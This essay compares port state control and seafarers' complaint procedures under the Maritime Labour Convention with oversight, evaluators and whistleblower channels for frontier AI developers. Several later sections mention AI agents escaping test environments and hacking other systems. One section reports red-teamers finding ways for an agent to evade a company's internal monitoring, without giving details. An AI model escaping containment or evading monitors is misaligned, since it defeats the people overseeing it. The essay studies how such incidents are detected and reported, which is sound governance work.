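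Owners rarely defy a detention. The Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), lists 45 bans from the region's ports between 2023 and 2025, when there were around 2,000 detentions. Only one of these bans was for sailing out of detention, while 33 followed repeated detentions and 11 concerned ships that failed to call at an agreed repair yard.

### Ships from countries outside the treaty

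Under Article V(7) of the MLC, the "no more favourable treatment" clause, ships from countries that have not ratified the convention can in practice get closer attention than ships from countries that have. The Paris MoU tells its inspectors to carry out a more detailed inspection of any ship from a non-ratifying country. Yilmaz points out in *A Review on the Amendments (2014-2022) to the Maritime Labour Convention* that they may also detain the ship for failing to comply.

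This rule extends the treaty's effect to ships from countries that have not joined it. Without the rule, a shipowner could save money by registering in such a country, and governments would have a reason to stay out to attract those owners. Instead, the owner has to meet the same standards in most major ports anyway, and lacks the certificate that would usually end an inspection early. The United States, for example, is outside the treaty. European and Canadian inspectors checked American ships 47 times in 2025 and detained none, according to the Paris MoU.

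The rule applies only if the port state has itself ratified the treaty. Mexico, Papua New Guinea, Peru and Vanuatu, four of the 22 member authorities in the Tokyo MOU (the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris MoU), had not done so by the end of 2025. They carried out about 6% of the region's inspections. The rule also does not cover ships that never enter port. The leaders of the Paris MoU warn that possibly substandard ships are passing through members' coastal waters without stopping at a port.

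### How port states share data and choose ships

No port state can inspect every ship, so the regional groups pool their results and concentrate on the ships they consider risky. The EU's maritime safety agency maintains the Paris database, called THETIS. An inspector in Spain can see what a colleague in Poland found, and inspectors are likely to give more attention to a ship with a poor record.

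The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows that high-risk ships accounted for 41% of inspections and low-risk ships for 13%. Australia, a member of the Tokyo group, estimates how likely a ship is to have an accident and how likely inspectors are to have to detain it. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *2025 Annual Inspections Report* (2026) shows that inspectors examined 42% of eligible ships that year.

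The Paris MoU also ranks flag states on white, grey and black lists, using three years of results. Its benchmark is a 7% detention rate, with a margin for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93). Comoros had 254 inspections, which gives a limit of 25 detentions, and its ships were detained 59 times. The limit for the white list uses the same formula with the last two terms subtracted.

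These arrangements are based on memoranda between maritime authorities, which are easier to set up than a new treaty but easier to interrupt. The Tokyo MOU's central database is in Moscow, and its link to the Paris MOU's database is currently suspended.

Shared procedures have not produced uniform enforcement either. In 2025 China detained ships in 6.96% of its inspections and Vietnam in 0.10%, although high-risk ships made up a similar share of inspections in both countries (49% and 44%). Differences between the ships may explain some of this seventyfold gap, but its size suggests that inspectors or their superiors apply the rules very differently. A seafarer's chance of getting help therefore probably depends a good deal on which port the ship visits next.

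### What inspectors found in 2025

The latest annual figures cover safety and pollution faults as well as labour conditions. AMSA's *Maritime Labour Convention Annual Report 2025* gives the Australian labour figures separately, but Australia's inspections also count towards the Tokyo total.

| 2025 | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU | Australia (AMSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 | 2,769 |
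| Detentions for any reason | 688 (4.18%) | 1,255 (3.53%) | 133 (4.8%) |
| Labour deficiencies | 10,734 | 7,429 | 1,185 |
| Labour deficiencies per 100 inspections | 65 | 21 | 43 |
| Of these, deficiencies in conditions of employment | 1,230 | 348 | 105 |

The regional totals are not strictly comparable, because the Tokyo MOU records some working and living conditions under older headings outside its labour category. In all three columns, though, inspectors recorded far more problems with health protection, medical care, food and accommodation than with conditions of employment, the category that covers contracts, wages and hours. In Australia, conditions of employment made up only 9% of labour deficiencies.

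Detention over labour conditions is rare. Australia detained 12 foreign ships for breaches of the MLC, or about one for every 230 inspections. Most owners may comply, or may correct problems before an inspector has to detain the ship. Inspectors may also miss some of the worst problems. AMSA's data at least partly support the last explanation. Most of the complaints it receives concern conditions of employment, and it concludes that problems such as underpaid wages are "not readily observable during inspections".

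### The 2024 campaign on wages and contracts

From September to November 2024, the Paris and Tokyo groups ran a joint campaign targeting this weakness. Inspectors added a common questionnaire to their normal checks to establish whether contracts met the treaty's requirements and whether seafarers received the right wages, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Report of the 2024 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Crew Wages*.

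In the Paris region, inspectors detained 30 of 3,863 ships (0.78%) over the campaign's topics, and the Paris MoU concluded that owners were applying these parts of the treaty well. Med MoU's *First results of the 2024 CIC* (2025) reports a similar rate for the same campaign in the Mediterranean, with four detentions directly linked to the topic in 561 campaign inspections (0.71%).

These figures probably overstate compliance, because a ship could pass a check that only compared the company's wage records with the contracts even if its crew was underpaid. In June 2025 a seafarer on the Seacon Yokohama told AMSA about unpaid wages and excessive work. The company's records showed full payment in line with the contracts, but the crew's bank statements showed that much less had arrived. A crewing agent had made unauthorised deductions and issued false bank documents. AMSA detained the ship.

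### Whether inspection makes ships safer

Statistical studies give better evidence than detention rates, which can rise either because ships are getting worse or because inspectors are getting better at choosing which ships to inspect. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, analysed 4,080 inspections by the Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001. They modelled the number of deficiencies on each ship, controlling for factors such as age, type and flag, and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of deficiencies at the next one by 63%.

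The effect is large, but the study measures only what inspectors recorded. A ship that happens to be in unusually poor condition at one inspection tends to look better at the next, whatever the inspector did. Owners may also learn what inspectors look for and fix only that, and ships that stop calling at Swedish ports drop out of the comparison.

Knapp and Franses (2007) studied accidents instead, in *Econometric Analysis on the Effect of Port State Control Inspections on the Probability of Casualty*. They combined records of more than 180,000 inspections under several regional systems with data on shipping casualties, and estimated that one inspection reduced the probability of a very serious casualty by roughly 5%. Accidents are a better measure than deficiencies, which a shipowner can hide or fix before an inspector arrives. But the effect on accidents is harder to estimate, because inspectors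 choose ships they expect to be dangerous. Inspected and uninspected ships therefore differ from the start, and a statistical model can correct only for the differences that the data describe.

Together, the studies make it likely that inspection improves the physical safety of ships, but they offer little evidence about pay, hours or the treatment of people who complain. Both also use data from before the MLC took effect in 2013. Inspectors can see a corroded lifeboat hook for themselves, but they can learn a seafarer's real working hours only from records or from what the seafarer is willing to say.

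### False records

Those records are often wrong. *A Culture of Adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), a study for the World Maritime University, found that crews widely altered their records of work and rest to appear compliant. Crews who kept honest records could face awkward questions from the company as well as from inspectors. Cardiff University's 2025 study of 1,240 cargo-ship workers and 1,202 cruise workers adds to the evidence that inspectors see falsified records.

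Research of this kind relies heavily on what workers report, and it cannot establish how many of the records inspected in a given year were false. But seafarers have little obvious reason to invent stories about falsifying their own hours, and the practice fits the pattern in the Australian figures. Falsification also makes a clean inspection weaker evidence that a ship is well run. If everyone on board has agreed to record ten hours of rest, the hours sheet will match the posted schedule, and an inspector may have no grounds for looking further.

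Researchers have therefore asked for inspections that go beyond the documents. In a 2022 study of 377 cases in which owners abandoned their crews, summarised by Yilmaz, Sampson recommended closer inspection of unpaid wages and living conditions. An inspector can sometimes expose a false record by comparing it with another that the crew did not think to change, such as the ship's port entry times. This takes time, and is much easier if the inspector already knows which record is false.

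AI regulators will face the same difficulty, because the company under inspection writes the account of its own safety tests. That account may well be accurate, but a regulator needs some way to check it against logs, the model itself or what the testers remember.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act is the closest AI counterpart to port state control. It also binds foreign developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU, so it does for one market what Article V(7) does for shipping.

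The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if these are not enough to assess compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information or refusing access.

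The Commission can therefore read what the developer has written and test the model without a tip from an insider. Testing gives it an advantage over a ship inspector, who cannot rerun last month's night watches to see how long they lasted. In the London case, the Commission's experts could try to reproduce the escape from the test environment. However, they would need to know what to look for and might also need the evaluator's test set-up. They would also struggle to learn from the model alone that somebody had reported the problem and that the release team had dismissed it.

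The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention private interviews with staff, a significant gap given the Paris MoU's careful instructions to inspectors on how to conduct them. If officials chose a dozen testers from a staff list and interviewed each separately for the same length of time, the developer would struggle to identify who had raised a concern. But most of the relevant staff work in California or London, where the Commission has no authority to summon them.

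The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026). Because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves, these cases do not show that the Commission could have discovered the incidents on its own.

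They may also show how far the Commission's powers reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers this kind of testing. But under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, the Commission could examine a finished model but would have little power over the testing ground where the escape happened. The question would also matter for the London evaluator's report, which concerns a model still a few weeks from release.

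The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, much as a ship inspector can detain a ship. The Commission's order takes longer, because the developer has procedural rights and the Commission may begin with a structured dialogue. It also stops less activity, because the developer could still run the model in its own offices and sell it in other countries.

In shipping, a serious breach of seafarers' rights can itself justify detention, but the AI Act does not list retaliation against an employee as a reason to withdraw a model. The Commission can act against a model because it is dangerous or because the developer has broken its duties as a provider. If a developer broke the no-retaliation promise in the EU's code of practice, the Commission might treat this as a sign that the developer's safety arrangements were not working, but that is much weaker protection than detaining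 a ship until its crew is paid.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have better access than any official who works from documents. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

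Evaluators with this kind of access can find problems that nobody has reported to them. Earlier in 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) runs when they started. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. A regulator relying on published documents would probably have missed this gap.

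An evaluator who stays for months can also compare what staff say in meetings with what the company later publishes, much as a ship inspector might compare an hours sheet with a port log. An evaluator whose agreed scope covers only monitoring systems, though, may never see the test results that worried an employee nearby. The employee could tell the evaluator, but American laws that protect reports to managers and public authorities would not necessarily protect a conversation with a non-profit's researcher.

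These evaluators have no power equivalent to detaining a ship. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank for long periods, but bank examiners belong to a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish its findings and hope that customers, investors or governments react. The prospect of such a reaction may be a strong incentive for a company that cares about its reputation, and OpenAI did close the monitoring gap. But the evaluators are there because the company agreed to let them in. Neither arrangement is yet two months old, and nobody knows how either company will respond to a report that could delay an important release.

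The evaluators could be much more useful to a regulator that could act on their findings. The person who examines a ship's hours sheet can also stop the ship, but in AI the people with the best view of the evidence work for a different organisation from the officials who can block a sale. The company can also redact what passes between them.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new international organisation that would set minimum standards for AI oversight and certify the jurisdictions that met them. Each government would still regulate its own companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would refuse to export key inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions. The proposal draws partly on existing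 bodies that oversee shipping, aviation and money laundering.

Without a tip, such an organisation's auditors could still read a country's laws, count its inspectors and ask how often those inspectors had penalised a developer. They could also ask whether insiders had a safe way to report, and make one a condition of certification. But they would see little of what happened inside a particular laboratory, and would have to rely on a national regulator that might have seen only the company's documents.

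The Paris MoU's records show that a country can keep a good rating while many of its ships fail inspection. For a ship to qualify as low risk, its flag state must be on the white list and have been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Panama meets both conditions, yet inspectors in the Paris MoU region detained Panamanian ships 103 times in 2025, in 5.4% of inspections, which is above the regional average. Panama remains on the white list because the formula allows a large fleet many failures. That may be reasonable for a flag with thousands of ships, but a country with three or four frontier developers would need a different standard, because a single bad developer could cause most of the harm.

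The proposal's equivalent of detention would be the loss of certification, a much less targeted penalty. A port state detains only the ship that broke the rules, but trade restrictions would hit every AI company in the country, including those that had behaved well, as well as foreign customers who depended on them. The restrictions would therefore be hard to use against the United States, where the developers of the strongest public models are based, and governments would probably hesitate to impose them over one evaluator's disputed test result.

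## How complaints are made, and who uses the channels

A port inspector usually needs somebody on board to point out which wage account is false. The MLC lets seafarers do this through an onboard complaint, made within the ship and company, or an onshore complaint, made to an official in port.

### Complaining on board

Under Regulation 5.1.5 of the MLC, flag states must require their ships to have a fair and quick procedure for handling complaints about any alleged breach of the convention. Under the convention, ships should try to settle complaints "at the lowest level possible", but a seafarer may always go straight to the master or to an outside authority, and may have someone accompany or represent them. Every seafarer must receive a copy of the procedure, with contact details for the authorities in the flag state and in their country of residence, and the name of somebody on board who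 can give impartial advice in confidence.

The convention's non-binding guidelines describe the usual steps. The seafarer complains to the head of their department or another superior officer, who tries to settle the matter within a time limit that suits its seriousness. If that fails, the seafarer can take it to the master, who should deal with it personally. The last stage is the shipowner's office ashore, which should also have a deadline. Each complaint and decision should be recorded, and the seafarer should get a copy.

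The time limits appear only in the guidelines, so a flag state can meet the binding standard without setting a number of days. Some states back the procedure with penalties. An owner of a UK-registered ship who breaks the rules on onboard complaints may commit a criminal offence, according to the British government notice *MSN 1849 (M) Amendment 1 Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2026).

An onboard complaint is confidential but not anonymous. Seafarers' Rights International (SRI), a research centre on maritime law, advises seafarers to include their personal details and name any witnesses. The officer who receives the complaint therefore knows who made it, and may well be the person who assigns that seafarer's work.

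### Complaining in port

Regulation 5.2.2 gives seafarers the right to complain to an official in any port of a country that has joined the convention. The procedure has five steps:

1. The official makes an initial investigation and, where appropriate, considers whether the seafarer has tried the onboard procedure.
2. Where appropriate, the official tries to get the complaint settled on board. The official may also carry out a more detailed inspection.
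3. If the inspection reveals a serious enough breach, the official must detain the ship.
4. If the breach is less serious and the complaint remains unsettled, the official notifies the flag state and sets a deadline for it to propose a plan of correction.
5. If that fails too, the port state sends the official's report, with any reply from the flag state, to the head of the ILO. It also informs the local shipowners' and seafarers' organisations.

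Under the guidelines, an official who receives a complaint about the whole crew's conditions should consider a detailed inspection. For an individual grievance, the official should normally suggest the onboard procedure first, unless there is a good reason to skip it, such as fear of reprisal or a slow or inadequate procedure. Australia's *Onboard and onshore complaints*, published by AMSA, likewise recommends trying the ship's procedure first but lets seafarers complain directly.

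Others besides the seafarer can complain. A port official can order a more detailed inspection based on information from a trade union, a professional body, an association or anyone else with an interest in the ship's safety. *MGN 487 (M) Amendment 2*, another British notice, repeats this definition of a complaint for officials in UK ports.

### Where a complaint can stall

The onboard procedure may exist but go unused. In January 2024 a seafarer on the Nicholas GS complained to AMSA, through the ITF, about excessive hours. AMSA's *Maritime Labour Convention Annual Report 2024* reports that inspectors found false records of work and rest, and a complaints procedure that nobody was using. If AMSA had required the crew to try that procedure first, the complaint would probably have gone no further.

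A port official can also expose the complainant while trying to help. The guidelines tell officials to hear the master and the shipowner, and it is hard to negotiate a settlement on board without telling the master what the complaint is about. Maritime NZ's *Maritime Labour Convention (MLC)* says New Zealand's authority will make a "strong effort" to protect the source, but the authority also checks whether anyone has used the onboard procedure and examines the records. If those records contain a single recent complaint about unpaid overtime, and an official then asks about unpaid overtime, the master can work out who complained.

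The convention requires flag-state inspectors to keep the source of a complaint secret and forbids them to hint to the shipowner that a complaint prompted the inspection. For onshore complaints, it requires only "appropriate steps" to protect confidentiality.

Ships also leave port, so by the time a port official's deadline for the flag state expires, the ship may be in another ocean with a partly different crew. AMSA reports that Australia received 26 complaints in 2025 from ships outside its waters. AMSA cannot board those ships, so it refers the complaints to the flag state or the next port, and may place an alert on the ship in case it comes back. It expects whoever receives the referral to protect the complainant's identity, but has no obvious way to enforce this.

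The last step, a report to the ILO, creates a record that unions and others can use. It does not get anyone's wages paid, and it relies on governments that may neglect their paperwork. SRI (2024) studied enforcement of the MLC worldwide and found states that had ratified the convention without putting it into national law, and states that did not report their compliance to the ILO. It estimated "very approximately" that implementation and enforcement were 65% successful. That figure combines findings from every region, so it is a rough impression and weak evidence about complaints in particular.

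### How many seafarers use the procedures

In an SRI survey of crews, 80% of respondents had an onboard complaint procedure but only 17% had ever used one, according to *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* (2025) from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB). Reasons for not reporting included fear of retaliation, fatigue and not knowing their legal rights.

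IHRB does not give the survey's date, its sample size or how SRI chose respondents. It is also unclear whether the 17% refers to all respondents or only to those with a procedure. If it refers to all respondents, about 21% of those with a procedure had used it. If it refers only to those with a procedure, about 14% of all respondents had used one. Some seafarers may also never have complained because they had nothing to complain about.

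The 80% who reported having a procedure is perhaps the more worrying figure, because the convention requires one on every ship it covers. The other fifth were on ships that broke this rule, were on ships outside the convention, or had a procedure and didn't know. There is some evidence for the last explanation. In The Mission to Seafarers' *Survey on Fees and Charges for Seafarer Recruitment or Placement*, 35.7% of respondents did not know how to complain about recruitment fees, corrupt demands or the unlawful retention of their documents.

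Surveys of people who had something to report are more useful. IHRB's *Seafarers and illegal recruitment fees* (2024) draws on a 2024 survey of 2,627 seafarers, conducted with the recruitment platform Turtle. It found that 31% had been asked to pay an illegal recruitment fee. Of those asked, nearly three quarters paid and only one in five reported the demand to the authorities, even though there is a clear rule against the fees. These seafarers wanted a job from the person making the demand, which may make them more reluctant to report than a crew already at sea.

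Reporting is sometimes more common. CHIRP, a British charity that runs a confidential reporting scheme, describes a survey of 276 UK seafarers about sexual offences at work. Among victims and witnesses, 62.7% had reported an offence, but fewer than a third of those who reported were satisfied with the outcome. So at most about one in five victims and witnesses reported an offence and were satisfied. The sample was small and may not represent UK seafarers in general. Still, people who expect an unsatisfactory outcome have a reason to stay silent even if nobody threatens them.

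Seafarers may also distrust officials. In an older SRI survey, reported by Marine Link, 46% of those who answered the question said they would be reluctant to cooperate fully with accident inquiries. Some feared that investigators would use what they said against them.

### Complaints to Australia

Australia publishes unusually detailed complaint figures. Each complaint can raise several concerns, so the rows on concerns do not add up to the total.

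| Australia | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 320 | 261 | 173 | 169 |
| Directly from seafarers | 180 | 159 | 109 | 102 |
| Through the ITF (and, in 2025, the Australian maritime union) | 92 | 40 | 19 | 22 |
| Through welfare groups | 13 | 24 | 18 | 13 |
| Concerns about the journey home | 197 | 56 | 32 | 23 |
| Concerns about employment agreements | 194 | 41 | 34 | 40 |
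| Concerns about wages | 53 | 58 | 49 | 41 |
| Concerns about hours of work and rest | 29 | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Labour deficiencies per 100 inspections | 34 | 42 | 41 | 43 |

AMSA received 169 complaints in 2025, slightly above the pre-pandemic level of around 152 a year implied by its five-year average of 185.4 for 2016 to 2020. Complaints have nearly halved since 2020, but according to AMSA's *MLC complaints data*, that year's total was double the 2019 figure because pandemic border closures kept crews on board past the end of their contracts.

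The changes in what people complained about fit this explanation. Complaints about the journey home and about employment agreements fell steeply after 2020. Complaints about wages fell much less, and those about hours rose from 29 to 50.

In 2025 AMSA recorded 28.4% of complaints as resolved and 23.7% as unsubstantiated. It issued deficiencies in 19.5% of cases, referred 20.1% to the flag state and passed 8.3% to the Fair Work Ombudsman, Australia's workplace regulator. Readers cannot tell from the "resolved" figure whether the seafarers got what they had asked for. An unsubstantiated complaint may still be true, especially if it concerns working hours on a ship where the whole crew has adjusted the records.

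AMSA detained five ships over labour conditions after investigating complaints, or about one for every 34 complaints, compared with one for every 230 inspections overall. Complaints should lead to detention more often than inspections do, since a complainant already suspects a breach, but the size of the difference shows how much tips help inspectors.

### Better ships or more fear

A fall in complaints could mean that ships have improved or that crews have become more afraid to speak. AMSA reads the high share of complaints that come directly from seafarers as a sign that they know their rights and trust the authority. That share rose from 56% in 2020 to 60% in 2025, but only because complaints through the ITF fell faster than direct complaints, which dropped from 180 to 102.

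Labour deficiencies rose from 34 to 43 per 100 inspections between 2020 and 2025, which suggests that ships have not improved generally. But few of these deficiencies concern conditions of employment, the subject of most complaints. Deficiencies in that category fell from 5.2 per 100 inspections in 2024 to 3.8 in 2025, which is weak evidence of improvement because inspectors so often miss these problems. On balance, the end of the pandemic explains most of the fall in complaints since 2020, and the figures do not show whether fear has grown or shrunk.

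Differences between flags raise the same problem. Liberian ships accounted for 27.0% of complaints about foreign ships in 2025, Panamanian ships for 17.7% and Marshall Islands ships for 15.6%. These are three of the largest open registries, so many of their ships visit Australia. The Isle of Man had the highest rate of complaints per port arrival, at 1.1%, followed by the Bahamas, Greece and Liberia at 0.8%. Hong Kong and Japan had the lowest, at 0.1%.

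AMSA suggests that a high complaint rate may indicate a riskier flag. It could equally mean that crews know how to complain and don't expect to be harmed for it. The numbers are also small. The Isle of Man's rate was 0.3% in 2024, and AMSA's percentages imply that the jump came from complaints rising from one to about five. If a regulator punished flags for high complaint rates, owners would have a reason to discourage complaints.

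To tell whether conditions are better or people are more afraid, someone has to ask them confidentially whether they had a problem and whether they reported it, as IHRB and Turtle did with recruitment fees. The same applies to an AI company whose internal channel receives no reports in a year, because the count alone doesn't show whether there were no problems or employees were afraid to report them.

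### Outside bodies that carry complaints

The ITF has inspectors in ports around the world. They cannot detain a ship, but they can talk to the crew, judge whether the problem breaches a contract or the convention, and take it to the company or to an official with the power to act. Welfare missions do similar work with less legal expertise. In July 2025 the Mission to Seafarers told AMSA about crew concerns on the Navios Ray, including excessive workload, missing wage documents and having to buy their own drinking water. AMSA found that the ship was not offering cash advances regularly and that the master had exercised undue influence over the crew. It recorded deficiencies and closed the complaint once the company corrected them.

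A seafarer who goes through an intermediary can complain under an organisation's name. The seafarer can also consult the intermediary before deciding whether to complain, and the intermediary can follow the case after the ship has sailed. *Representation of seafarers' occupational safety and health* (Graham and Walters, 2020) explains why crews may need this help. Research on land-based workplaces finds that workers influence safety more through representatives than by speaking up alone, particularly if their jobs are insecure. Merchant ships rarely have a union presence on board. Their crews average only 20 to 30 people, often of several nationalities, who work through agencies and change frequently. Graham and Walters interviewed 26 seafarers in Liverpool and 15 officials, negotiators and inspectors, and concluded that the MLC does too little to make representation work at sea. They studied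 safety representation, not complaint procedures, but a seafarer without a representative is likely to find complaining difficult too.

Confidential reporting schemes have a different purpose. CHIRP, for example, knows who sent a report but removes identifying details before discussing the problem with a company or publishing the lessons. Such a scheme can reveal a problem shared by many ships, such as a badly designed ladder, without starting a case against any of them. It is less useful to someone who wants unpaid wages quickly.

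Intermediaries depend on contact with seafarers, and most of that contact produces no complaint. The Mission to Seafarers reported visiting 6,065 ships in Australia in 2025, while welfare groups of all kinds passed 13 complaints to AMSA. Most visits are about transport, companionship or a phone connection. That may be part of their value, because a master who sees a chaplain come aboard has no particular reason to think that someone has complained.

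### Channels for AI insiders

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal process through which safety staff can anonymously report catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. The company must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

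SB 53 is stronger than the MLC's onboard procedure on timing, because the MLC sets no binding deadline for an answer, but it is weaker on support. A seafarer has the right to bring a companion and to know the name of an impartial adviser, and SB 53 gives AI insiders neither right. It also lets the company run the process itself. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the channel, independently of the executives and the legal team, and that insiders should ideally be able to report through it directly to the board.

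Bommasani and colleagues did not specify which government body should receive reports, but called for established channels that are secure and potentially anonymous. The European AI Office opened such a channel in November 2025, an online tool that accepts reports in any official EU language about suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can remain anonymous and still answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. The inbox is valuable because technical reports nearly always raise questions, and officials cannot put them to someone who sends an anonymous letter.

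| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymity | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLC onboard complaint | Any seafarer on the ship | Confidential, but the officer knows the name | Officers, the master and then the shipowner try to settle it |
| MLC onshore complaint | Any seafarer in port; unions and others can also prompt an inspection | The official must take steps to protect confidentiality | The official investigates and may detain the ship |
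| SB 53 internal process | Safety staff in California at large developers | Yes | Monthly updates to the insider; quarterly reports to officers and directors |
| EU AI Office tool | People with information about a suspected breach of the AI Act | Yes | The office can ask questions and use its powers over the model |
| AIWI's Third Opinion | AI insiders with a concern | Yes | Independent experts answer questions but cannot act against the company |

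Third Opinion, one of AIWI's services, gives insiders some of the help that seafarers get from the adviser on board a ship. An insider who is unsure whether a test result is alarming can ask independent experts without revealing confidential information. AIWI also directs insiders to specialist lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers insiders grants for their defence. Unlike an ITF inspector, AIWI cannot visit the workplace and talk to whoever is there, so insiders have to know that it exists and contact it themselves.

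Companies also have their own policies. Microsoft's frontier safety framework lets employees report concerns through the company's existing channels, "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, gave Microsoft 75% for a strong speak-up culture and quoted that sentence as evidence. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. In the same year, Anthropic promised staff in its safety policy an anonymous way to report possible breaches of that policy.

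A score of this kind measures what a company promises. The Nicholas GS also had a complaints procedure on paper, and in SRI's survey the gap between having a procedure and using it was more than 60 percentage points. To judge a company's culture, an outsider would need to know how many staff have used the channel, how long the company took to answer and whether those who used it would do so again.

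Hardly any such figures are public for AI companies. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter is evidence of distrust, since its signatories asked for an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent body with relevant expertise, but they are not a random sample of staff. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on disclosures from safety staff. The report will show how many disclosures go to the state, but not how many stay inside the companies or how many people decide to say nothing. Ganz and Koch want every authority that receives reports to publish the number of cases, their outcomes and the time they took. A regular anonymous survey of staff, which no law yet requires, would provide most of the remaining missing information.

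### An illustrative anonymity calculation

A promise of anonymity gives little protection if the content of a report identifies its source. This example uses invented numbers to show how quickly that can happen.

Someone on a cargo ship with a crew of 22 reports that an engineer switched off an alarm during a night watch. Only the 5 engine staff would have understood what happened, and only 2 of them were on watch. If the master considers everyone in the remaining group equally likely to have made the report, the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 22 (4.5%) to 1 in 5 (20%) and then to 1 in 2.

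If 400 people at an AI company have access to a new model and one of them reports that it escaped its test environment, a random guess at who reported it has a 1 in 400 (0.25%) chance of being right. The chance rises to 1 in 12 (8.3%) if the guess is limited to the 12 people who worked on the evaluation, and to 1 in 3 if it is limited to the 3 of them who saw the result. The AI insider starts in a group 18 times larger than the seafarer's but ends up almost as exposed. Access logs, which record who opened which file, could make it easier to identify those 3 people than it would be on a ship.

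Employers also suspect some people more than others. Suppose one of the 3 possible sources has already objected to the release in a meeting, and managers think that person is 8 times as likely to be the source as each of the other two. They would then put the probability that this person is the source at 8 ÷ (8 + 1 + 1), or 80%. A company rule requiring staff to raise concerns internally first would often create this situation.

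The official who receives the complaint can make the group of suspects larger again by asking the company for a wider set of records. If the official asks for that one test result, the three people who saw it are the only suspects. If the official asks for every escape during testing in the past six months, and there were four such tests with three different witnesses each, there are 12 suspects.

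Routine inspection also helps conceal informants. Suppose a regulator sends a developer ten requests for test records a year, two of which follow a disclosure. A manager who assumes that a given request came from a disclosure has a 1 in 5 chance of being right. Multiplied by the 1 in 3 chance of picking the right person, this gives about 7%. If the regulator asks for records only after a tip, the figure goes back to 33%. Similarly, the MLC's ban on hinting that a complaint prompted an inspection works because flag states must inspect their ships regularly anyway. The European Commission's powers over AI models are still new, so a developer that receives a narrow question from the Commission today might reasonably suspect a tip.

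### Who should receive reports, and how they should act on them

An insider is harder to identify when the recipient has other reasons to ask for the same information. A regulator that regularly reviews test records can hide a disclosure among its ordinary work. A newspaper or a parliamentary committee usually can't, and publishing a distinctive detail lets any reader narrow the list of suspects. An outside evaluator already working inside the company might provide good cover if its agreed scope includes the relevant tests.

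Whoever receives a report should find out which details would identify the source before showing any of it to the company. The AI Office can do this through its inbox. The recipient should check again before passing the report to another authority, because each transfer lets more people see it, and the Australian referrals suggest that the first recipient keeps little control over what happens next. Sometimes no wording will protect the source. The official then has to choose between exposing them and leaving a danger unaddressed, and should at least warn them before exposing them. If the danger is grave enough, the official may have to act over the source's objection.

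Shipping's preference for settling complaints at the lowest level suits some matters better than others, and even a complaint about food can need an official to step in. In September 2025 AMSA received a complaint that the HL Midland had too little fresh fruit and vegetables. The master first said that provisions were on order, and AMSA had to inspect the ship before fresh food arrived. The same approach is poorly suited to a dispute over a dangerous AI model, because the lowest level may be the team that wants to release it. An internal channel for such reports should lead to people who have authority over the release and no stake in its date, and they would need technical help to judge the result.

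Speed is a harder problem. As Ganz and Koch note, the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires acknowledgement of a report within seven days and feedback within three months. Under SB 53, an insider might wait a month for the first update. The London evaluator finds the escape a few weeks before the model goes on sale, so a recipient could meet all these deadlines and still answer after the release. A port official, by contrast, can board a ship on the day of the complaint and stop it from sailing. AI authorities need a faster procedure for reports about an imminent release, starting with an order to preserve the logs, ideally within a broader request that does not point to a single test.

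The evaluator may already be unable to stay anonymous. The release team in California knows who found the escape, because it has argued with the evaluator about whether the test was faulty. If the AI Office then asks about the same test, the company will have a good idea who reported it, even if the inbox is secure. The evaluator would have to rely on the law against retaliation instead of anonymity.

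## What happens to seafarers who complain

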